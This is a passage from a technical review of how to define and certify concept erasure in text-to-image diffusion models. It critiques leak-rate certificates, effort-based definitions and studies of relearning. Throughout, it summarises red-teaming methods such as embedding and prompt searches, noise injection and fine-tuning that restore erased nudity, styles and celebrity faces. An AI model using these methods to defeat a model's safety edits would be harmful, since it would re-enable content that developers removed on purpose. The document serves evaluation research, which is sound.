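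The finishing tests, in which the erased model completes a picture that the original model began, extend $V$ to partly denoised latents. The definition then depends on how much of the concept the input already contains. After 49 of the 50 steps, the church is nearly complete and any model would output it. After ten steps, a rough layout exists, and a model never trained on churches might well turn it into a church too. A rate such as 62.1% for UCE therefore has to be compared with that model's rate before it can count as a measure of retained knowledge. A very low rate is also ambiguous, since a model that steers away from churches could finish fewer of them than a model never trained on them.

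Inpainting, where the model fills in a masked part of a picture, is even less informative. The mask covered a square of 225 by 225 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the pictures from each of the seven erased models, compared with 78% from the original, quite possibly because most of the object remained visible. CLIP similarity, which Lu and colleagues computed only inside the square, separated the models better, with scores of 29.5 for the original, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. A worst-case definition that allows masked pictures should likewise apply only to the part that the model adds. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) gives a good reason to include such inputs, namely that defences based on adversarial training have remained limited to text.

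Another probe keeps the ordinary prompt but adds extra noise at every sampling step, so the latent can reach regions that the usual sampler rarely does. It generates 24 pictures per prompt and keeps the one with the highest CLIP similarity. The concept was recognised in 21.9% of the kept pictures for UCE, 30.7% for ESD-x and 27.7% for ESD-u. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models still encode the concept and only weakly guide away from it. However, picking one picture from 24 tends to raise this rate even without extra noise. At UCE's ordinary rate of 4.4%, 24 independent pictures would include at least one recognisable object about 66% of the time. The comparison needs the best of 24 ordinary pictures as its baseline.

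The latest version of the study adds a probe in which a small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in noisy latents, steers each denoising step towards it. Lu and colleagues report that this exposed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other probes. Because the classifier learned from examples of the concept, this probe too may have supplied the concept rather than revealed what the model retained.

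### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues use the probes to distinguish two ways in which erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model keeps its ability to draw the concept but directs prompts elsewhere. In destruction-based removal, the concept becomes less likely even without any prompt. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear:

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(x)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y).$$

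For a picture $x$ of a church, avoidance lowers $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the word "church" given the picture, while destruction lowers $p(x)$, the probability that the model generates the picture from an empty prompt.

The probes suggest that most existing methods avoid the concept rather than destroy it. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u are the clearest examples of avoidance, while gradient ascent and the task vector method come closest to destruction. When Lu and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style in small steps, the pictures generated from his name degraded gradually under gradient ascent and the task vector method. Under ESD, they changed more abruptly and became varied. The distinction isn't strict, because STEREO resists the embedding search but still finishes a fifth of the pictures when it takes over from the original model after ten steps.

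A low $p(x)$ has two defects as a definition of removal. First, a perfect filter reduces the probability of every picture in $C$ to zero, with or without a prompt, so the filtered model counts as a case of destruction even though all its knowledge is intact. Second, if the original model draws a Van Gogh from an empty prompt only once in 10,000 pictures, confirming a tenfold reduction takes hundreds of thousands of samples. The distinction is more useful for explaining why some searches succeed than for testing whether a model has lost a concept.

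### Failed searches and the need to keep something

A single input can show that a model fails the worst-case definition, but a failed search can't show that the model meets it, because the best input found only gives a lower bound on the supremum, and longer searches tend to find more. Pham and colleagues' embedding search produced no recognisable churches from a model treated with Forget-Me-Not, a method that suppresses the model's attention to the concept's words. In experiments by Xiang and colleagues, a search over words produced churches from a Forget-Me-Not model in 98% of cases. The two groups may have used differently trained copies, but relying on the first result alone would have been badly misleading.

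The results for the three test cases are almost the reverse of those under the retraining definition. The filtered model passes for texts, embeddings and chosen seeds with $\varepsilon=0$, because the judge inspects the picture whatever input produced it. It fails only when the user can remove the filter. The never-trained model fails for chosen seeds, may fail for embeddings, and can even fail for texts if it generalises to the concept from a detailed description.

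As with the average limit, the ruined model passes for every text and embedding at any practical tolerance, so the definition needs a second clause about what the model keeps, for example

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_u(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid y)\big)\le\rho\quad\text{for every } y \text{ on a stated list of unrelated prompts.}$$

The two clauses are hard to satisfy together. A model can produce a Van Gogh from a description that doesn't name him, so the erased model has to block descriptions of his style while still following similar descriptions of other painters' styles. The filtered model's distribution does this, so the clauses are consistent. But nobody has shown that a denoiser can do it for all $10^{352}$ texts through its weights alone, and no search could establish that one does.

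## Certified leak rates over a region of prompts

Mansi and colleagues propose a compromise between testing a few prompts and ruling out leaks from every possible text. They choose a region of embeddings around the concept, draw random samples from it, and calculate a certificate, which is an upper bound on the region's leak rate that fails only with a small, stated probability.

### How attack success grows with the budget

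They base their case against ordinary testing on an experiment with SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few sampling steps. They erased sexual content from it separately with ESD, UCE and TraSCE, which steers the sampler without any training. Then they attacked each version with three kinds of prompt search, using budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries and five random seeds for each budget.

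At 100 queries the attack success rate was 0% for all three models, so a developer who stopped there would have reported perfect erasure. At 10,000 queries the rate was 8% for ESD, 60% for TraSCE and 65% for UCE, and it had not levelled off for any of them. Results also varied more between seeds as the number of queries grew, with rates of up to 20% for ESD and 80% for the other two.

Mansi and colleagues conclude that the curves cannot be used to tell how much further they would rise. Such predictions have worked somewhat better for language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) drew queries at random and measured how often each produced a harmful answer. The highest rate among the queries grew in a regular way as the number of queries increased. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they could predict the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 queries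 to within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. But their queries were drawn independently, whereas a prompt search uses earlier results to choose new prompts, so it may not follow the same pattern.

Attack success rates also tend to leave out the effect of the seed. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) points out that a prompt that looks safe in a first test may still produce the removed concept with another ordinary seed. Drawing fresh noise for every image lets a certificate account for this.

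### The certification problem

Let $v_c$ be the embedding of a reference prompt that contains the concept, and let the columns of a matrix $U$ be directions in embedding space that matter for the concept. The region consists of every embedding within a distance $r$ of $v_c$ along those directions:

$$S_r=\{\,v_c+U\alpha:\ \|\alpha\|_2\le r\,\}.$$

Next, choose a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over this region. The quantity of interest is the leak rate for an embedding drawn from $\mathcal D$,

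$$p^*=\Pr_{v\sim\mathcal D,\ \xi}\big(g(v,\xi)\in C\big).$$

The exact problem is to compute a number $B$ that is certain to satisfy $p^*\le B$. As written, it has a trivial solution, $B=1$, so the difficulty lies in finding a useful $B$. That would require checking a continuous region and all the sampler's noise with an ideal judge, which Mansi and colleagues call intractable. Their statistical version asks for an estimate $\hat B$, calculated from samples, such that

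$$\Pr\big(p^*\le\hat B+\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability that the certificate is wrong, and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for errors of measurement.

### The theorem

The procedure starts from prompts about the concept and moves each prompt's embedding along a chosen direction, which Mansi and colleagues call steering. An embedding classifier then tests whether the moved embedding still carries the concept. If it does, the erased model generates an image from it, and a detector checks the image.

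Let $F$ be the event that steering fails, meaning that the moved embedding no longer carries the concept. Splitting the leak rate by whether this happens gives

$$p^*=\Pr(F)\Pr(\text{leak}\mid F)+\Pr(\neg F)\Pr(\text{leak}\mid\neg F)\;\le\;\Pr(F)+\Pr(\text{leak}\mid\neg F).$$

The inequality assumes the worst about failed steering, by counting every failure as a leak. It also replaces $\Pr(\neg F)$ with 1.

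Neither term on the right is directly observable, because both classifiers make mistakes. If a classifier mislabels a share $e$ of cases, the rate measured with it differs from the true rate by at most $e$. The proof therefore adds both classifiers' error rates, $e_1$ and $e_2$.

That leaves four numbers to estimate from samples: the share of failed steering, the share of flagged images and the two error rates. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to fall short. If $n$ measurements are independent and lie between 0 and 1, their average falls short of its expected value by $s$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2ns^2}$. To keep that probability below $\delta_i$, one needs

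$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta_i)}{2s^2}.$$

The chance that at least one of the four estimates fails is no greater than the sum of the four separate chances. With probability at least $1-\sum_i\delta_i$, then,

$$p^*\le\hat p_{\text{steer}}+\hat p_{\text{image}}+\hat e_1+\hat e_2+\sum_{i=1}^4 s_i .$$

Mansi and colleagues calculate the sample sizes needed for violent content in SDXL-Turbo, a larger fast model, before any erasure. For each of the two text quantities, they allow a sampling error of 0.005 with a failure probability of 0.001. For each of the two image quantities, they allow an error of 0.015 with a failure probability of 0.004. The four failure probabilities add up to 1%, and the formula requires 138,156 text samples and 12,270 images.

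Steering failed in 26.8% of cases, and the detector flagged 15.8% of the images. The error rates of the embedding classifier (13.4%) and the detector (13.7%), plus the sampling allowances, add up to 0.311. With 99% confidence, the leak rate is therefore at most $0.268+0.158+0.311=0.737$.

### What a perfect erasure would score

Only about a fifth of that 73.7% comes from images that the detector flagged. Suppose someone erases violence perfectly from the denoiser and the detector flags nothing. The text encoder hasn't changed, so steering fails just as often, the embedding classifier makes just as many mistakes, and the bound falls only to 57.9%.

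The filtered model and the ruined model would both get this same 57.9%, although their true leak rates are practically zero. A never-trained model that kept the text encoder and didn't generalise to the concept would also get 57.9%. Many models can therefore meet a strict limit on $p^*$, but this procedure could not certify that any of them does. As with the earlier leak limits, excluding the ruined model requires a separate clause.

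Erasing the concept from the text encoder would make the score worse. If no embedding carried the concept, steering would fail every time and the bound would exceed 100%.

A more direct calculation avoids most of this. Because the definition of $p^*$ covers every embedding drawn from the region, whether or not a classifier finds the concept in it, one can generate an image from each embedding, take the share of images that are flagged, and add only the detector's error rate and two sampling allowances. Embeddings that don't appear to carry the concept probably leak less often than the rest. If so, the bound in the example drops from 73.7% to 32.5% or less, and a perfect erasure would have a bound of 16.7%.

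### Six methods on two models

Mansi and colleagues computed certificates for six erasure methods on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. The methods include SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the concept, and CoGFD, which separates the features of combined concepts. The concepts were ten styles, ten celebrities and three kinds of harmful content (hateful, sexual and violent). For comparison, they ran three attacks. MMA-Diffusion and P4D optimise prompts against the model, while Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts with a genetic algorithm and never queries the erased model. P4D works only on SD-Turbo.

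Each cell below gives the average certified bound on SD-Turbo, followed by the success rate of the best attack.

| Method | Styles | Harmful content | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 39.5% (38.4%) | 28.9% (27.9%) | 10.5% (6.9%) |
| ESD | 63.7% (60.0%) | 20.8% (19.4%) | 55.2% (40.0%) |
| MACE | 42.7% (50.2%) | 21.9% (25.0%) | 53.6% (15.0%) |
| SSD | 54.6% (38.3%) | 71.1% (46.7%) | 65.2% (13.3%) |
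| UCE | 5.1% (2.5%) | 49.2% (48.3%) | 5.3% (3.4%) |
| CoGFD | 8.2% (5.4%) | 19.5% (18.9%) | 9.5% (8.6%) |

Across both models, the bound was higher than every attack in 32 of 36 cases. Mansi and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks underestimate the true leakage, most of all for celebrities. This doesn't follow, since a loose bound would also be higher than the attacks. Even the trivial bound of 100% would have been higher in all 36 cases. SSD's 65.2% for celebrities may reflect real leaks that the attacks missed, or mostly failed steering and classifier errors, and the published averages don't separate these explanations.

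The count of 32 also depends on the attackers' budget, a dependence that certification was meant to remove. Each attack in these runs produced at most 500 prompts per concept. In the budget experiment, attacks on UCE's model for sexual content reached 65%, well above the 49.2% average of UCE's certificates for harmful content. Several other margins are about one percentage point or less, so longer searches would probably have reversed some of them.

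The lowest bounds also seem too low given the classifiers' reported accuracy. On SD-Turbo, the two classifiers were right 94.2% and 93.1% of the time. Their error rates and the sampling allowances add up to 16.7%, but five of the bounds in the table are below that, and one SDXL-Turbo bound is below the corresponding total of 16.4%. UCE's bound on styles is 5.1%, and the sampling allowances take up 4 percentage points of it. That leaves 1.1 points for both classifiers' errors, failed steering and actual leaks combined. Either the classifiers were far more accurate on those concepts than their reported accuracy suggests, or the published bounds leave out some of the error terms.

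Attacks exceeded the bound in four cases, three involving MACE and one involving CoGFD, where the gap was only 0.2 percentage points. Mansi and colleagues explain that the successful prompts were barely coherent, so the steering direction may have missed them. One prompt for Shirley Temple, for example, mixes word fragments with "candy childhood" and "hollywood". They suggest training the steering direction on such prompts, but also call them unrealistic. Calling them unrealistic is a weak defence of a guarantee about adversarial prompting, since an attacker has no reason to write coherent English.

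### An average, not a maximum

The four cases don't contradict the theorem, because the attacks don't measure $p^*$, which is an average over $\mathcal D$. Mansi and colleagues write that their bound "holds uniformly over the concept neighbourhood", but $p^*$, like the average limit over prompts, can be low even if a small part of the region leaks every time. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a low leak rate for each prompt separately.

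The distribution of prompts matters as much as the region. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that even a test with no failures on one distribution sets no limit on failures under another, unless some further assumption connects the two. This is because all the failures may lie among prompts that are almost never sampled in the test but that an attacker almost always uses.

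An average is the right measure for inputs that nobody chooses on purpose, such as typing errors. In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) estimated how often random typing errors change what a text-to-image model draws. They argue that the share of harmful errors is more useful than knowing whether one exists, because every application accepts some risk. This argument doesn't carry over to people who search for a leak, because they choose their prompts on purpose.

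The region in the experiments is also much smaller than the general definition suggests. $U$ has a single column, so the region around each prompt is a line segment in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions. The steering distances lie near the embedding classifier's decision boundary, so the procedure tests embeddings that barely express the concept. An attacker might do better with embeddings that express it strongly.

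It might, however, be possible to bound the maximum leak rate over such a small region. Wang and colleagues assume that the probability of a concept can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between the denoiser's internal activations. Suppose a similar rule held for embeddings, with $L=0.5$ on a segment 10 units long. Testing 101 evenly spaced points would then determine the leak rate everywhere on the segment to within 0.025, apart from sampling error. With ten directions instead of one, the same grid would need more than $10^{20}$ points. Nobody has proved such a value of $L$ for a real model, and Wang and colleagues estimate theirs from ordinary variations of prompts.

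### Six hundred prompts, 138,156 samples

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent measurements. In the main runs, the 138,156 text samples come from 600 prompts per concept, with about 230 steering distances for each prompt. The 12,270 images come from the same prompts, about 20 for each. Mansi and colleagues reply that the inequality requires only fresh randomness in every trial, not different prompts, and each trial has its own steering distance and noise.

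They are right if the certificate covers only those 600 prompts. For a claim about prompts in general, the prompts are also a sample, and 20 images from one prompt give less information than 20 images from different prompts. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the number of samples by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of samples per prompt and $\rho$ is their correlation. The 12,270 images are then equivalent to about 4,200 independent ones if $\rho=0.1$, and about 1,100 if $\rho=0.5$.

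A stricter remedy is to average the results for each prompt first, then apply Hoeffding's inequality to the averages. The worked example used 714 prompts, which gives 714 averages. The four sampling allowances then grow from a total of 0.04 to about 0.26, and the bound for the unedited model rises from 73.7% to about 96%.

Even 714 may be too high a count of independent trials in other cases, because a language model produced the prompts for each celebrity by paraphrasing a single template, "An image of" followed by the name. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that treating related test questions as independent makes error margins too narrow. *BEAVER* (2025), a verification method for language models, avoids the problem by treating each prompt as one trial. It computes a definite verdict for each of 300 sampled prompts, then uses the verdicts to compute an exact binomial interval for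 the share of risky prompts.

The exact binomial interval would also give a tighter bound when leaks are rare. If none of 12,270 independent images showed the concept, the upper bound on the leak rate at the confidence used here would be 1.5% with Hoeffding's inequality and about 0.045% with the exact calculation.

### Errors measured on other pictures

The proof adds the detector's error rate and treats it as constant everywhere. Mansi and colleagues trained their classifiers to distinguish prompts about the concept, or images made from those prompts, from unrelated material based on web captions. This is easier than judging an erased model's output, which may contain half-recognisable faces and faint traces of a style.

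Suppose a detector is wrong on 5% of the validation images but misses 60% of faint imitations of Van Gogh, and 30% of the erased model's images are faint imitations. The detector flags only 12% of the model's images. Adding 5% for its errors gives 17%, just over half the true rate of 30%. The certificate would be wrong however many images the developer generated.

The error term can also make the bound far too high. The standard correction for an imperfect judge, which *ScopeBench* (2026) applies in a test of AI agents, uses two separate accuracies: the share of real cases that the judge catches, $a$, and the share of harmless ones that it clears, $b$. From a flagged share $q$, it estimates the true rate as

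$$\frac{q+b-1}{a+b-1}.$$

If the detector in the worked example were right 86.3% of the time on both kinds of image, flagging 15.8% of images would imply a true rate of only about 3%. The certificate instead adds 13.7 percentage points to the 15.8%. Both corrections need accuracies measured on images like those the detector will classify.

The procedure's guarantee is fairly narrow. If the detector's error rate holds for the erased model's images, the average leak rate over short segments around 600 known prompts is below the stated bound, with 99% confidence for each concept. This is still more informative than an attack success rate, because it accounts for the sampler's noise and doesn't depend on anyone's skill at searching for attacks. The procedure also takes 25 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 114 for P4D. A company could use it to find out how often ordinary requests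 for a concept still produce it, if it draws the prompts from its own users and checks the detector on the erased model's images.

### Deterministic bounds

A deterministic guarantee would avoid sampling. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) derives one for a method that subtracts the concept's direction from the prompt embedding. The proof compares the result with an ideal embedding, which is that of the same prompt without the concept. It assumes that the ideal embedding produces no trace of the concept, and that the concept's presence in the image changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance between embeddings. The concept's presence is then at most $\lambda$ times the distance from the ideal. The first assumption may not hold, because Wang and colleagues got horses from erased models with the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack", which doesn't mention a horse.

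*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds that hold at every point of a continuous region without any such assumption about smoothness. The method collects a layer's activations for the unwanted concept and finds the few directions in which they vary most. It then marks out a box along those directions that contains most of the activations, with a protected box on either side. Training may change the layer's response freely inside the middle box, but a penalty discourages changes in the protected ones.

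Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, gives the penalty. Suppose an update raises one weight by 0.2, and the protected range for its input runs from $-3$ to $-1$. The output then changes by between $-0.6$ and $-0.2$, whichever input in the range occurs. The sum of the squared endpoints, 0.40, is an upper limit on the squared change, whose true maximum is 0.36. For a whole layer with weight change $\Delta W$ along the chosen directions,

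$$\|\Delta W z\|_2^2\le\|\ell\|_2^2+\|u\|_2^2\qquad\text{for every } z \text{ in the protected box},$$

where $\ell$ and $u$ list the lowest and highest possible change of each output.

This is a true maximum over a region, which the certificate of Mansi and colleagues doesn't provide, but it applies to the content the model should keep, not the concept being removed. Another theorem in *BARRIER* covers the middle box, but it sets an upper limit on how strongly the update can erase there, and a guarantee of removal would need a lower limit. Miksa and colleagues state that their results don't show whether the concept is gone, and that nothing certifies a particular trained model, because training only discourages changes in the protected boxes. Someone with both sets of weights could still calculate $\ell$ and $u$ for the finished layer, but the result might be large.

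Attacks on the erased model confirm that protecting other content doesn't stop the model from generating the removed concept. After BARRIER removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, ordinary prompts still produced it 3.2% of the time. Pham and colleagues' embedding search succeeded in 13.7% of cases, Ring-A-Bell in 16.8%, and a prompt search called UnlearnDiffAtk in 37.9%.

Certifying removal with interval arithmetic would be hard because one would have to carry a box of embeddings through every layer of the denoiser, at every sampling step, and then through the detector. Miksa and colleagues treat each layer separately because a box passed from layer to layer tends to grow until it gives almost no information about the output.

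## A minimum effort to bring the concept back

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further until the concept returns. Because this always works with enough effort, a definition that allows further training must limit the effort. Removal reaches level $B$ if no permitted procedure requiring at most $B$ effort makes the model produce the concept with probability at least $p$.

Write $\mathcal A$ for the set of permitted procedures, $c(a)$ for the cost of procedure $a$, and $P_{a(M)}(C)$ for the leak rate of model $M$ after someone applies $a$ to it. The elicitation effort is the lowest cost that succeeds:

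$$E_p(M)=\inf\{\,c(a):\ a\in\mathcal A,\ P_{a(M)}(C)\ge p\,\}.$$

If effort comes in whole units, such as queries or images, the definition requires $E_p(M)>B$. The worst-case definition is the special case in which any input from the set $V$ takes no effort and everything else is forbidden.

### What the cost counts

Effort can be measured in queries, optimisation steps, training images or changes to the sampler. A website operator can limit queries and doesn't release the weights, so the number of queries is the relevant measure there. Someone who has downloaded the model mainly needs computing time and example images.

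A model that is hard to break by one measure of effort can be easy to break by another. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a search over embeddings succeeded more than twice as often on the UCE model as on the ESD-u model. But when they added noise during sampling, the ESD-u model produced the concept more often than the UCE model. The noise also sometimes brought a concept back in models treated with STEREO or gradient ascent, where an optimised search with the same prompt and seed had failed.

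Computing time could be a common measure of effort, but it leaves out the data and hardware a person needs. Photographs of a private person may be much harder to get than a graphics processor. Even the number of training steps is an incomplete measure, because steps differ in size. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) scores image classifiers by how long they take to relearn deleted material, and the score's sensitivity depends on the step size.

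### The least-action barrier

Zhu proposes a measure of changes to the sampler, and this measure can be interpreted exactly as a probability. The least-action barrier is the smallest total change to the sampler's noise that makes every run produce the concept.

Suppose a model draws in two steps. It first picks a layout, which is swirling with probability 0.2 and plain with probability 0.8. It then finishes the picture, producing a Van Gogh with probability 0.4 from a swirling layout and 0.025 from a plain one. The leak rate is the overall probability of a Van Gogh, $0.2\times0.4+0.8\times0.025=0.10$.

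Suppose someone changes these probabilities so that every picture is a Van Gogh. The effort is the KL divergence of the new distribution of runs from the old one. Forcing a swirling layout and then a Van Gogh takes $\ln(1/0.2)+\ln(1/0.4)=2.53$ nats. Leaving the plain layout in 20% of runs takes less. The first step then takes $0.8\ln(0.8/0.2)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.8)=0.83$ nats and the second takes $0.8\ln(1/0.4)+0.2\ln(1/0.025)=1.47$, for a total of 2.30 nats, which is $-\ln 0.10$.

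Nothing cheaper exists. Let $P$ be the model's own distribution over runs, and $Q$ any distribution over runs that all end in $C$. For such runs, $P(\text{run})=P(C)\,P(\text{run}\mid C)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid C)\big)-\ln P(C).$$

The first term on the right is zero only if $Q$ is the model's own distribution conditioned on producing the concept. In the example, the model makes 8 of every 10 Van Goghs from a swirling layout, so the best mixture is 80 to 20.

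For a diffusion sampler that adds Gaussian noise at every step, shifting the mean of that noise by a vector $u_t$, measured in standard deviations, takes $\tfrac12\|u_t\|^2$ nats of effort. The total effort is the average of $\tfrac12\sum_t\|u_t\|^2$ over runs, and its minimum is again $-\ln P(C)$ in the limit of small steps. A leak rate of 50% corresponds to 0.7 nats, 10% to 2.3, 1% to 4.6 and one in a million to 13.8.

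An exact barrier above $B$ nats is equivalent to a leak rate below $e^{-B}$ for the stated prompt. Measured in nats, the effort definition is therefore a leak limit on a logarithmic scale, and it adds no protection against someone who trains the model or searches for another prompt. For a population of prompts, the barrier is $-\ln$ of the average leak rate, so it depends mostly on the prompts with the lowest barriers. If half the prompts have a barrier of 2 nats and the other half 100, the population's barrier is about 2.7 nats.

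The barrier could still be useful for leaks too rare to find by ordinary sampling. In a two-dimensional toy model, Zhu sampled under the optimised push and then reweighted the results to correct for it. This gave a probability of $2.9\times10^{-9}$ for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. The estimates are much less accurate for Stable Diffusion.

### Barriers and leaks in 18 erased models

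Zhu estimated the barrier for Stable Diffusion 1.4 by searching for one push per sampling step that made two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, both recognise the concept. Zhu then used other detectors to count leaks among 1,500 ordinary images from each model. The comparison covers 18 pairs of a concept (nudity or one of five kinds of object) and an erasure method. The rank correlation between barrier and leak rate was −0.76, where −1 would mean that a higher barrier always went with a lower leak rate.

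These are the results for the three methods that edit the weights to remove nudity. The last column converts the measured leak rate into nats.

| Method | Estimated barrier (nats) | Measured leak rate | $-\ln$ of the leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 1.8 |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 4.3 |

The barriers are in the right order, but their values are wrong. A barrier of 75.5 nats would mean that the concept leaks in about one of every $10^{33}$ images, but ESD's model leaked it in about 147 of 1,500.

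One likely reason is that the search finds a single push for a given seed, while the true minimum spreads over every route to the concept, like the mixture of layouts in the example. The search also uses a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise that a push could shift, so the computed value isn't the KL divergence of any change to that sampler. Longer searches lower the estimates. For churches erased with RECE, going from 60 to 150 iterations cut the estimated barrier from 240 nats to 146. Estimates from different starting points varied by 8 to 38 nats. Zhu accepts these limitations and bases the study's claims on rankings alone.

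Barrier estimates rank methods fairly well when the methods erase the same concept. In all 18 such comparisons, the method with the higher barrier leaked less. But 11 of those were easy to get right because they involve Safe Latent Diffusion, whose barrier is near zero. The other seven are better evidence but a small sample. The ranking can fail badly across concepts. UCE's model for gas pumps had an estimated barrier of 286 nats but leaked 26% of the time, more often than UCE's model for nudity, whose estimated barrier was 3.9 nats.

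Zhu predicted the order of the methods nearly as well from a much simpler measurement, the distance each had moved the cross-attention weights, and got 18 of 19 comparisons right. Anyone who has the original weights can calculate this distance without running the sampler, but it is useless for methods that don't change the weights. Some models with a high barrier still produced the concept under a text attack, as one would expect if the two tests measure different kinds of effort.

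### How far the detectors disagree

The nudity rates above come from NudeNet, a detector that looks for exposed body parts. Zhu also scored the same images with a classifier that judges the whole picture:

| Model | NudeNet | Whole-image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.2% | 44.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 85.5% | 43.1% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 20.2% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 3.5% |

Both detectors ranked the four models in the same order, but UCE leaked 1.7 times as often as ESD according to NudeNet and nearly six times as often according to the other classifier. When a third, CLIP-based classifier was added, agreement on individual images was poor. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.21.

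The disagreement matters more for an effort definition than for a ranking, because the definition contains the threshold $p$. With $p$ at 50% and the whole-image classifier as the judge, the original model would count as not producing nudity without further effort, since the classifier flags only 44.3% of its images. With NudeNet as the judge, the same model would count as producing nudity without further effort. Correcting for a detector's mistakes can also reduce a small measured rate to zero. Assuming that NudeNet catches 90% to 98% of real cases and clears 95% to 99% of harmless images, Zhu calculates that RECE's measured rate of 1.4% corresponds to a true rate between zero and 0.45%.

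### Recovery from unrelated pictures

For models that anyone can download, further training is the most important kind of effort, and it can undo an erasure by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then trained the models on pictures of other things. They erased 100 celebrities and trained on different celebrities in one task, and erased cars, ships and birds and trained on different objects in another. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images before and after the extra training. SDD is a fine-tuning method similar to ESD.

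| Method | Celebrities, before → after | Objects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% |
| EDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

The result for ESD and celebrities is strong evidence that the erased model had kept the faces, because pictures of other people can't teach a model what Andrew Garfield looks like. UCE's low figures are weaker evidence that UCE had removed the faces. They cover only this kind of training, and embedding searches restore many of the objects that UCE erases.

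The extra training also caused some models to produce an erased object when prompted for something else, such as a car when prompted for an aeroplane. A definition could easily overlook this, so the leak rate should also cover prompts for other things.

Suriyakumar and colleagues give a proof that some recovery is inevitable in a linear denoiser, which predicts the noise as $Wz_t$ with a single matrix $W$. They assume that erasure has set $W$ to zero in the directions that encode the concept, and that further training overlaps with those directions. This training then makes the weights there nonzero again.

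That conclusion about the weights is correct, but it doesn't show that the concept returns. The gradient in the erased directions is $-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the projection onto them, and it doesn't depend on the new pictures. Noise has a component in every direction, so training on any pictures teaches the denoiser to remove noise in the erased directions. If the new pictures contain nothing in those directions, the fully trained denoiser removes everything there, and the concept doesn't appear. The experiments therefore support the claim of recovery much better than the proof does.

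In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) measure how much training on related concepts brings an erased concept back. They trained erased models on ten related concepts in turn, with 50 generated images for each, after using a classifier to screen out images that showed the erased concept. The "revival point" is the number of related concepts it takes before a classifier recognises the erased concept in at least 30% of the model's images and the average CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the original model's. In terms of the definition, $p$ is roughly 30% and the effort rises in blocks of 50 images.

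Golf balls returned after 150 training images in SalUn's model and after 200 in ESD-u's. They did not cross both thresholds within 500 images in the models from UCE, MACE and Receler, which adds small trained modules. Van Gogh's style returned after 50 images in the models from SalUn and EDiff, and after 250 in ESD-u's. UCE had not properly erased the style, which appeared in 31% of its model's images before any extra training.

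The second threshold can cause a recovered concept to be counted as still removed. After the models were trained on all ten concepts, the classifier found nudity in 61% of images from Receler's model, up from zero, and in 70% from MACE's, up from 16%. *The Illusion of Unlearning* still lists nudity as never revived in either model, because their CLIP scores stayed below the threshold. Someone who wants a model that doesn't generate nudity would reasonably say that both removals failed.

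The effort needed to bring a concept back depends on the particular copy of a model. A later study, *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026), used the same base model as the earlier one and nearly the same test. Golf balls returned to ESD-u's model after 50 images instead of 200. UCE's model drew golf balls in 80% of images before any extra training, compared with 1% in the earlier study, and Aladawi and colleagues suspect its settings are the reason. A developer therefore can't assume that the effort measured for one trained model applies to another made with the same method.

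Aladawi and colleagues also tested an extra training step meant to harden erased models against recovery. With this step, Van Gogh's style peaked at 28.6% in the ESD-u model, just below the threshold of $p = 30\%$. The hardened model would have failed if $p$ had been 25%.

### Recovery from pictures of the concept

Someone who wants the concept back will train on the concept itself. *Erased or Dormant?* compared two ways of doing this on models from which ESD or UCE had erased one of ten kinds of object. Training on example pictures raised recognition of the erased object from 0.5% to 47.0% for ESD and from 11.2% to 58.3% for UCE. Reversing ESD's training objective instead raised it to 76.7% for ESD and 48.8% for UCE. The original model scored 74.9%.

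Recovering cassette players took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics processor, but the classifier recognised them in only 6.8% of the original model's attempts. More training doesn't always make a concept appear more often. After UCE, golf balls still appeared in 68.5% of images, and training on examples reduced this to 15.0%.

The reversed objective may not have tested what the erased model retained. The text describes the training signal as coming from the erased model, but the formula uses the symbol for the original model's weights. If the signal came from the original model, the concept may have come from there too, which would also explain why ESD's model recovered to almost exactly the original's level.

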